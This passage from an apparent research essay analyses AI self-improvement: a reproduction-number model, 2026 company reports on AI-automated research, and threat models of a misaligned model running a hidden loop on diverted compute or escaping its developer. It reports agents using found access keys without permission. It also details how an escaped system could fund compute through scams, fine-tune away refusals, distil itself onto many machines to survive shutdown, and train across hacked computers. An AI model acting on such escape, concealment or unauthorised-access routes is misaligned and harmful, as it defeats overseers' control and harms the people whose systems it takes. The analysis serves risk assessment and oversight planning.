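Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same threshold as a question about small gains. His reproduction number resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R*<sub>AI</sub> = χ*a*/σ.

In this formula, *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect that gets through review, experiments and training into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As in Yudkowsky's reactor example, gains grow from round to round if the result is above one and shrink if it is below.

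In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, σ starts at 2 and χ starts at 0.5, so *R*<sub>AI</sub> starts at 0.75. If the company became better at testing and adopting AI's ideas, so that χ rose to 0.8, *R*<sub>AI</sub> would rise to 1.2 without any change in the model's intelligence.

More compute makes research faster, but in the basic version of Burtsev's model it does not change the reproduction number, *R*<sub>AI</sub>. A company could therefore make rapid progress with *R*<sub>AI</sub> below one by spending a lot on compute. Another company's *R*<sub>AI</sub> could rise above one with no obvious change for some time, because gains multiply slowly at first, so a graph of benchmark scores would not show which company's *R*<sub>AI</sub> was above one.

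The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a system can improve. However much compute a company has, a gain can multiply by *R*<sub>AI</sub> at most about once per cycle. If *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain needs about ten months to double. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle, perhaps by testing each model less.

Burtsev's results depend heavily on how strong he assumes the feedback to be. Without feedback, his model takes 24 years to reach AI of broadly human ability and another 72 to reach superintelligence. With weak feedback, which keeps *R*<sub>AI</sub> below one throughout, these periods fall to about 21 and 53 years. With the strongest feedback he considers, they fall to four and a half years and less than six months. These are not forecasts, because he chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour and nobody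 has measured them.

### What companies reported in 2026

Public benchmarks are a poor guide to these quantities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. It adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point and proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff.

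In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

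Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, which it based on internal records such as Slack messages. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, Anthropic would have to eliminate half the time its research takes. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at the company, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.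 The real speedup could be larger than 1.35 times, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. This result is compatible with a smaller speed-up and with the growing role of AI in the index.

Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret. Its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* calls the real gain in productivity unclear. Longer code is not necessarily better, and some of it may be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticised Anthropic for relying on staff surveys in an earlier risk report, because METR had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such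 questions. METR thought the company had overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose what to study. A company could gain a lot from such an intern, but it would still depend on people for the parts of research that are hardest to define.

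*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI improves itself most reliably where something else can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. Choosing which problems matter is much harder to check, but there are signs of progress there too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison, run by Anthropic on its own model, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025.

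Safety decisions can also slow the loop. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, or 12% for research done by AI. If automation speeds up other research much more than safety work, a company may need longer pauses to keep its tests up to date.

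Most of this evidence comes from companies that chose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls such disclosure patchy and warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. On present evidence, AI is doing a fast-growing share of the work and probably speeding it up, but nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself.

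### A hidden loop with a small share of the compute

A misaligned model in a sanctioned loop would benefit from all of this progress because the developer would supply the compute, whereas a hidden loop would have only the compute it could divert. In the growth model above, the amount of compute affects *k*, so it changes the speed of research but not whether each doubling is shorter than the last. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion about *R*<sub>AI</sub>. A loop with very little compute could therefore be self-amplifying in principle, but it might be so slow that this made no difference for years.

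Suppose AI does all the research and λ is 0.8. A hidden loop with 5% of a company's research compute would work at 0.05<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 9%, of the speed the company could reach with all of it. The figure is higher than 5% because a smaller group repeats less of its own work. If the company triples its algorithmic efficiency each year, that efficiency doubles in less than eight months. The hidden loop would need almost seven years to double it alone. Even if skipping human review doubled the loop's speed, doubling efficiency would still take more than three years.

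A hidden loop could also build on the company's progress, however, because it could read the company's code and results. While the company doubled its efficiency, a loop with 5% of the compute could get roughly 7% ahead through its own improvements, and a loop with 25% could get roughly 26% ahead. That lead would shrink whenever the company's researchers found the same improvements.

Reading the company's results would not make the agents' loop self-amplifying, either. Burtsev shows that several research groups can be self-amplifying together even if none of them would be alone, but only if gains pass in both directions. Agents that took ideas from the company without giving any back would advance at the company's pace, plus a small addition of their own. If they slipped their discoveries into the company's official research, they could speed up both their own progress and the company's,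 but they would lose their lead.

Experiments could be a tighter limit. If a company still divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, its experiments could use as much compute each year as nine final training runs. A hidden loop with 5% of the total would have enough for half of one. It might run many small experiments instead, and good judgement could make up for much of the shortfall if Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity estimate is correct. If their lower estimate is correct, the loop would make almost no discoveries of its own that required large-scale tests.

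A hidden loop might still be able to train a successor. In two years, a loop with 5% of the company's compute could put as much compute into training as the company's final training runs use in one year, provided that it used the company's existing methods and ran no experiments. By then the company's algorithms would be about nine times as efficient, so the successor would be out of date before it was finished. Conitzer suggests that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself. The loop would have to find such improvements and keep the company from finding them first.

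With so little compute, agents would probably gain more by tampering with the company's next training run than by secretly building a better model. Methods that need less compute, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, could narrow the gap somewhat. The comparison would also change if the hidden loop had a much larger share of the compute, or if the company stopped its own research while the loop continued.

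## What an escaped model could gain with little compute

A hidden loop could use its developer's chips, but an escaped model has only the compute it can buy or steal. Its weights already contain the results of very expensive training, though, so it keeps its abilities and needs compute only to run itself and to improve further.

Renting a thousand H100s for a year would cost an escaped model $22–26 million, based on the price of $2.50–3 an hour per chip in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 METR analysis, copied on the Longterm Wiki, suggests that crime could pay for this, because AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market for business email scams. Nobody has shown that agents could win such a share.

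Some gains take very little compute compared with training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect on a benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers now use many of these techniques, so an escaped model would already have some of the gains and could not make them again.

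### Better scaffolds and memory

An escaped model could improve itself with the least compute by rewriting its scaffold and leaving its weights unchanged. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that does this. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive, and a separate model reads that version's test logs and proposes one change. The agent then edits its own code, and the new version takes a programming test. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

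After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. It had learned to edit individual lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, enough to rent a thousand H100s for about eight hours.

The gains also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original scaffold solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. An escaped system could therefore keep using an improved scaffold if it moved to a newer model.

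However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent that had only two tools. Their best version roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but not the best commercial ones. A model that escaped with its developer's scaffold would have less room to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes *Live-SWE-Agent*, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a separate search.

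Better memory can help too. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran a series of training experiments on a small model. The trained model averaged 53.8% across the tests when the agent received an organised summary of its earlier results, and 48.2% when the agent received the full, unsorted record.

According to the 2026 forecast about rogue agents, such agents might come up with new prompts and scaffolds. One commenter on the forecast guessed that a specialised scaffold puts a model about six months ahead.

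### More inference per task

An escaped model could also spend more compute on each task. If it solves a task in 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. But it has to recognise which attempt worked. That is easy in hacking, where the model can see whether it has gained access to the machine, but much harder when the task is to judge whether a plan will stay secret.

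This improvement takes no compute in advance, but it uses extra compute on every task. The 20 rented servers in the earlier estimate could produce about 15,000 tokens a second, or 1.3 billion a day. If an attempt takes a million tokens, that is enough for one attempt at each of 1,300 tasks or ten attempts at each of 130. A model with few chips therefore has to choose between attempting more tasks and improving its results on fewer. Extra attempts also help less when they all fail for the same reason.

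### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does change the weights, and for a very large model the first obstacle is memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights and the records used to update them. A model with ten trillion weights would need 160 terabytes, but a thousand H100s have only 80 terabytes. The escaped model could reduce the memory needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The frozen weights would take up about ten terabytes at one byte each.

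Rank and colleagues tested whether agents can fine-tune models by themselves. They gave each agent a small base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The chip cost at most about $30 per attempt. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions fine-tuned by the models' developers scored 51.1%.

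Most of that gain may have come from teaching the models how to answer. Showing the base models a few examples in the prompt was enough to raise their average to 18.1%. Agents did better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Liu and colleagues later got much better results by giving the agent a fixed workflow and a structured list of choices to combine. The agent had one GPU and 20 hours to improve Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on six benchmarks at once.

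| Benchmark | Base model | After 20 hours | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 41.8% | 87.6% | 93.8% |
| **Competition mathematics (AIME 2025)** | 3.3% | 3.3% | 53.3% |
| **Calling functions (BFCL)** | 0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| **Short programs (HumanEval)** | 36.6% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| **Graduate science (GPQA)** | 13.4% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| **Health advice (HealthBench)** | 13.4% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
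| **Average** | 18.1% | 53.8% | 69.5% |

The agent nearly matched or beat the official version on three of the easier tests but made no progress on competition mathematics. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, and did better than the same system running on GPT-5.4, which averaged 47.5%. An agent would therefore not need a stolen frontier model to do this kind of work.

Neither study shows that an escaped model could improve itself in this way. In both, the agent trained a base model much smaller than the one it ran on. An escaped frontier model's developer has already made the easy gains from fine-tuning it. The model might still fine-tune itself to specialise, for example in attacking a particular kind of network, or to remove any remaining tendency to refuse.

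An escaped model might also get help from better models. Some agents that Rank and colleagues tested found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data. With stolen keys, the escaped model could learn from newer models without running them itself.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. An escaped model could practise this way by setting up vulnerable machines and trying to break into them. It would not need people to write example solutions.

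Small experiments take little compute. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) lists a total of about 3,400 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a study that included both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A thousand A100s could do the same work in under four hours.

A frontier model would need far more compute. Suppose it has 2.5 trillion active weights and makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 16 billion tokens. Producing and then learning from each token takes about eight operations per active weight, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in all. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about nine days. In practice it could take several times longer, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text.

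The size of the gain is harder to estimate. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on short programs from 7.9% to 62.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.6%. The reinforcement learning ran for only ten hours on one GPU, so the result doesn't set a limit on what longer training could do. An escaped model could train for longer, but it would also need a large supply of varied tasks that it solves only some of the time.

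### Distillation into a smaller model

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model is usually less capable, but it can run on many more machines. One commenter imagined an AI that briefly seized a data centre and distilled its hacking skills into a model small enough to run on ordinary computers. The small copies would remain even if people shut down the data centre.

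The compute needed is modest. At 15,000 tokens a second, the large model could write a billion tokens of examples in about 19 hours. Training a model with 30 billion weights on these examples takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 16 hours on a single server with eight H100s.

A billion tokens might be enough to teach a narrow skill to a model that could already write code, but not to transfer everything the large model knows. The distilled model could run on more machines but would be less capable, and it might not share the large model's aims, a risk Salib describes. Distillation would therefore help an escaped system survive more than it would help it compete with a frontier developer.

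### Training a new model from scratch

Full retraining is far more expensive. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. If the escaped model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, repeating the run on those chips would take about 40 years and cost roughly $1 billion in chip rental.

The wait would be shorter if training methods kept improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A system that waits *t* years before it starts then needs a total of

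*t* + 40/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> years.

Starting at once means using inefficient methods, but waiting too long wastes time. The table gives the best waiting time for each of the three estimates of *r* from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Fall in required compute per year | Wait before starting | Length of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.9 years | 1.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 3.4 years | 0.9 years | 4.3 years |
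| 10 times | 2.0 years | 0.4 years | 2.4 years |

These totals are based on the escaped system learning of each new method as soon as the developers do. If the developers kept their best methods secret, it would have to discover them itself or wait for others to publish them. It would also finish with a model only about as capable as the one it already had. Training one with the equivalent of ten times as much compute would take another one to two and a half years, depending on *r*.

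With an income of $300 million a year, an escaped model could rent about 12,000 chips and repeat the original training run in a little over three years, even with no better methods. If the compute needed also fell threefold each year, the total time would be about two years. But the chips would have to be in one place with fast connections, unless the model could train across distant machines. A customer with no history seeking 12,000 connected chips would probably attract attention.

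### Catching up with a moving frontier

Better training methods would let an escaped model reach a given capability sooner, but they would not help it catch up with developers, who can use them too. A thousand chips running for a year provide one fortieth of the compute in a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run. If developers double the size of their largest run each year, the escaped model has to double its chips each year to stay at one fortieth. If it quadrupled its chips each year, it would catch up after about five years, but by then it would have 1.6 million chips, which would be extremely hard to hide.

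Improvements that need little compute have a similar limit. A better scaffold or a round of fine-tuning might improve an escaped model as much as several months of progress at the frontier, but the next gain is likely to be smaller, and developers can make the same improvements to their own models.

An escaped system might instead be able to steal the leading companies' progress if it were good enough at hacking, as one of Ngo's respondents pointed out. A second theft, of a newer model, would bring it back to the frontier at once. But it would have to get past the security of a company that knew about the first theft, and it would be handing its work to a model whose aims it did not know.

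An escaped model could legally download a newer open-weight model. In a related point, Segerie told Ngo that he expected the open-source community to drive much of the improvement in escaped agents by finding ways to shrink models and run them across many machines.

The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is therefore important, and the tests by Rank and colleagues give a rough indication of it. GLM-5, the best open-weight model they tested, scored 13.9%, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 9.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at about 17%. The study appeared in March 2026, which suggests a lag of four to six months at this kind of work. This estimate is very uncertain because scaffolds had a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one.

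The companies that make open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier with large budgets, big legal data centres and expert staff. An escaped system with a thousand rented chips has none of these and would fall behind much faster if it had to train its own models. It could stay within a few months of the frontier only by relying on other people's releases, which everyone else could use too, including the people defending against it.

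### What happens if developers pause

One of Ngo's respondents thought rogue AIs were scary mostly because they might overtake companies that had slowed down. Whether they could depends on how far behind the rogue AIs have fallen and how quickly they are still improving.

A simple model shows when the pause would matter. Suppose a system escapes with a frontier model and then improves at a fraction *s* of the developers' usual pace. If they pause *T* months later, it is (1 − *s*)*T* months behind. It continues at the same speed, so it catches up after another

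(1 − *s*)*T*/*s* months.

| Speed of the escaped system | Pause starts 6 months after escape | Pause starts 2 years after escape |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the developers' pace | 16 years | 65 years |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| 25% | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 2 years |

Without a pause, the system never catches up at any of these speeds. A partial slowdown helps it only if the developers move more slowly than it does. If they slowed to a fifth of their pace, a system at 3% or 10% would still fall further behind.

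The escaped system would probably be near the top of the table. In the growth model used earlier for hidden loops, a group's speed scales with its share of compute raised to the power 0.8. With a thousand chips, the system would progress at about 0.4% of the pace of a company with a million chips, and with 12,000 it would progress at about 3%. Even a long pause might then end before the system caught up through its own research.

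One-off gains could matter more. A system six months behind the developers would catch up immediately if it found a scaffold worth six months of progress, unless the developers already had one as good. The gain might not last, because a pause that banned only large training runs would let developers keep improving their own scaffolds.

The rules for open-weight models could be just as important. If developers of these models continued during the pause, an escaped system could keep upgrading to their new models for free and overtake the paused companies without doing any research. A pause that covered every developer would stop the release of new models and might also slow the public research that reduces the compute needed for training. If *r* fell to 1.5, the shortest total time for retraining on a thousand chips would rise to more than nine years.

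So the respondent's claim is mostly right about systems that need to compete with frontier developers. It does not apply to hacking or fraud, because an escaped system would not need to catch up with anyone to do either. Greenblatt judges that self-exfiltration becomes more important if a pause of more than five years is likely. This fits the table, in which a system at 10% of the usual pace takes 4.5 years to catch up after an early escape. A pause would also change the ranking of the two hazards by stopping sanctioned self-improvement loops.

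AI companies now face this question. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. Slowing down to address Pachocki's concern would give more time to improve to the agents Ball worries about.

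A hidden loop could gain even more from a pause than an escaped model could. With 5% of a company's million chips, it would have 50,000, and the official research that normally outpaced it would have stopped. Inspectors might miss it if they checked only that the company had cancelled its large training runs, so they would also have to check what the remaining chips were doing.

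## Whether scattered computers could train a better model

An escaped model that needed thousands of chips would have trouble renting them in one place without attracting attention. It might instead rent or hack machines in many places and train a new model across them. This is harder than running copies of itself on those machines, because machines that train one model together have to keep sending each other very large amounts of data.

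### Why training needs fast links

In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide up training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works through a different share of the text. At every step, each machine calculates how its share would change each weight. The machines then average these changes and apply the same update, so they start the next step with identical weights. No machine can continue until the exchange is finished. In a data centre, this exchange happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

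Prime Intellect, a company that trains models across distant machines, says links within a cluster run at up to 800 gigabits a second. Links between scattered sites range from 100 gigabits down to 200 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, each update to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days to exchange. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the full run would last about 5,000 years.

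### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting machines train separately for much longer before they compare results. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. A "worker" in this method can be one machine or a whole cluster with fast links inside it. Each round has five steps:

1. All *k* workers start with the same weights, θ<sub>old</sub>.
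2. Each worker trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. *H* is typically 500.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights, θ<sub>*i*</sub>, from the old ones. The average difference is Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>*i*</sub>).
4. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights. Plain averaging would give θ<sub>old</sub> − Δ, but Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds.
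5. Every worker receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

In a test of this method, eight workers trained a model with 150 million weights to a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model tested had just 400 million weights, and adding workers beyond eight brought little further benefit.

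Adding workers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued up to 10,000 workers, they would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each. A full copy is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. The table shows how long a copy takes to send at different speeds, and how much delay this adds per step if the machines exchange weights only once every 500 steps.

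| Link speed | One exchange | Delay per step, at one exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits a second (home upload) | 44 minutes | 5.3 seconds |
| 200 megabits a second | 13 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 160 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 800 gigabits a second (within a cluster) | 0.2 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |

A connection of one gigabit a second is too slow for ordinary training, which would wait 160 seconds after every step. DiLoCo makes it usable by cutting the wait to the equivalent of 0.3 seconds a step.

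But the example leaves out several difficulties. The usual method of averaging makes each machine send and receive about twice the size of the model, so the delays would roughly double. Each worker also needs enough memory to train a complete copy, which at 16 bytes per weight is 160 gigabytes. That is the entire memory of two H100s and far more than a gaming card has. Finally, the example treats the machines as equally fast and perfectly reliable. In the original method, fast workers wait for slow ones at the end of each round, and a worker that fails can hold up the rest.

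### Later versions

Several newer methods deal with these difficulties. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. If the machines also round each number they send to four bits, they need about a hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism uses.

SparseLoCo sends even less. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, rounded to two bits. Each worker keeps a running record of what it left out and adds it to later rounds, so small changes can still have an effect.

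*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for unreliable and uneven hardware. Workers never wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, allows a short grace period for slower ones, and gives more weight to workers that have processed more text. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later. Both methods produced models of about equal quality, each with five billion weights.

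The same system could use extra chips that were available only some of the time. When the number of workers periodically rose from four to 16, training took 38% less time and the model was no worse. The number of hacked machines would also vary from day to day. However, the experiments ran on Google's own chips with simulated failures, and nobody was trying to disrupt the training.

Machines with little memory need a different method, pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compressed those results to about a hundredth of their size, which made training possible over ordinary internet connections.

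### The largest runs so far

The table lists four models that developers trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figures assume six operations per weight per token, a rule of thumb.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INTELLECT-1** (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes, with 112 H100s |
| **Consilience** (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
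| **Covenant-72B** (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone, about 17 contributing at a time |
| **Pluralis-8B** (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone, 330 nodes over 40 days |

The earlier models were weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so the best open run of early 2026 roughly matched a data-centre model nearly three years older.

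Covenant-72B was trained with SparseLoCo. Each participant had at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and trained for 20 minutes before each exchange. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, over links limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, an exchange took 8.3 minutes.

The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the others. After compression, each participant's update would be about two gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. If the machines had waited for all these transfers, they would have spent a little over 60% of their time training, not the reported 94.5%. Either the links were faster, or much of the transfer happened outside the pause the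 researchers measured.

Pluralis-8B is a smaller model, but it was trained under conditions closer to those an escaped system would face. Most of the machines had consumer chips and home-style internet connections, and participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run still processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same nominal computing power would have, and the model was almost as good as one trained centrally.

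0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier and larger record, a model with 107 billion weights that it trained in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second links. The claim comes from a company press release that compares the models by size, which is a poor measure of how much training a model has received. The company said in March 2026 that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights and test results.

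Developers can also use these techniques, over much better network links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect several of their own clusters from communities that train over the public internet. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites. Low-communication training would help an escaped model use scattered chips, but it would not necessarily narrow the model's gap with developers.

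### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

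Epoch AI doubts that it will, because somebody has to supply the chips. It compares internet training with two networks that pooled many owners' computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt data centre, which could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

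On this basis, Epoch AI thinks internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. It considers bandwidth a solvable problem, but in December 2025 it did not expect such networks to reach the frontier this decade. Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, so the 2026 runs are not evidence that twentyfold growth has continued.

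Both comparisons also involve people who chose to take part. Volunteers ran Folding@home openly on their own machines, and Bitcoin miners bought special equipment because they expected to make money. An escaped system might pay its hosts too, but it would have to raise the money first. If it took the machines without permission, their owners would have a reason to remove it.

### Why running a model is easier

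Inference needs much less communication than training. In the earlier estimate, 20 servers with eight H100s each could together run a model with ten trillion weights, because each server had to pass on only about 32 kilobytes per token and the weights didn't have to move once they were in place.

Those servers could also be far apart if the work was not urgent. If each of the 19 links between them added a delay of 50 milliseconds, one token would take about a second, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take more than two and a half hours. But the servers could generate thousands of answers at once, so their total output might still be high.

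Training the same model would require 160 terabytes of memory, which would fill 250 of these servers instead of 20. Each DiLoCo worker has to hold a full copy, so even two workers would need 500 servers, or 4,000 H100s, with fast links inside each group of 250.

The link between the two groups would be a smaller problem. At one gigabyte a second, the speed in the earlier estimate, sending the weights would take about five and a half hours. Spread over 500 steps, that is 40 seconds a step, and compression like SparseLoCo's would cut that to under a second. For a very large model, the main difficulty is therefore finding sites big enough to hold it. Pipeline training could in principle spread one copy over smaller sites, but Pluralis-8B has less than a thousandth as many weights as such a model.

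### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered computers, because most of the machine time goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference that each machine can do separately. Updating the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations per token as producing the attempts, but producing them is slow because chips generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching weights from memory.

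The machines do not need the latest weights, either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they can make attempts with weights that are a few updates old, often two to five, while newer ones download. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes contributed, and the machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. This was partly because the system discarded groups of attempts it could not learn from, such as groups in which every attempt scored the same.

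The amounts of data are manageable. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so the 1.6 million attempts in the earlier reinforcement learning example would total 64 gigabytes. A full copy of a model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, is also 64 gigabytes and takes about eight and a half minutes to download at one gigabit a second. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the machines would have to download only the small set of added weights.

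This arrangement would suit an AI worm unusually well. Its copies would already be trying to break into machines, and each attempt has a clear result. They could send records of those attempts to a single group of connected chips, which would use them to train an improved model and send it back. Nobody has tested this, and the worm would gain little if most attempts failed or if the model learned the same thing from all of them.

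Some of the chips still have to sit close together. Even Prime Intellect, a company committed to scattered training, used a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger successor. Each site that makes attempts also has to be able to run the model. A model with 32 billion weights fits on one or two data-centre chips, but one with ten trillion needs about 160 chips, at one site or across a chain of sites. Ordinary hacked computers could help to train a small model in this way, but not an escaped frontier model.

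### Whether a hidden population could do the same

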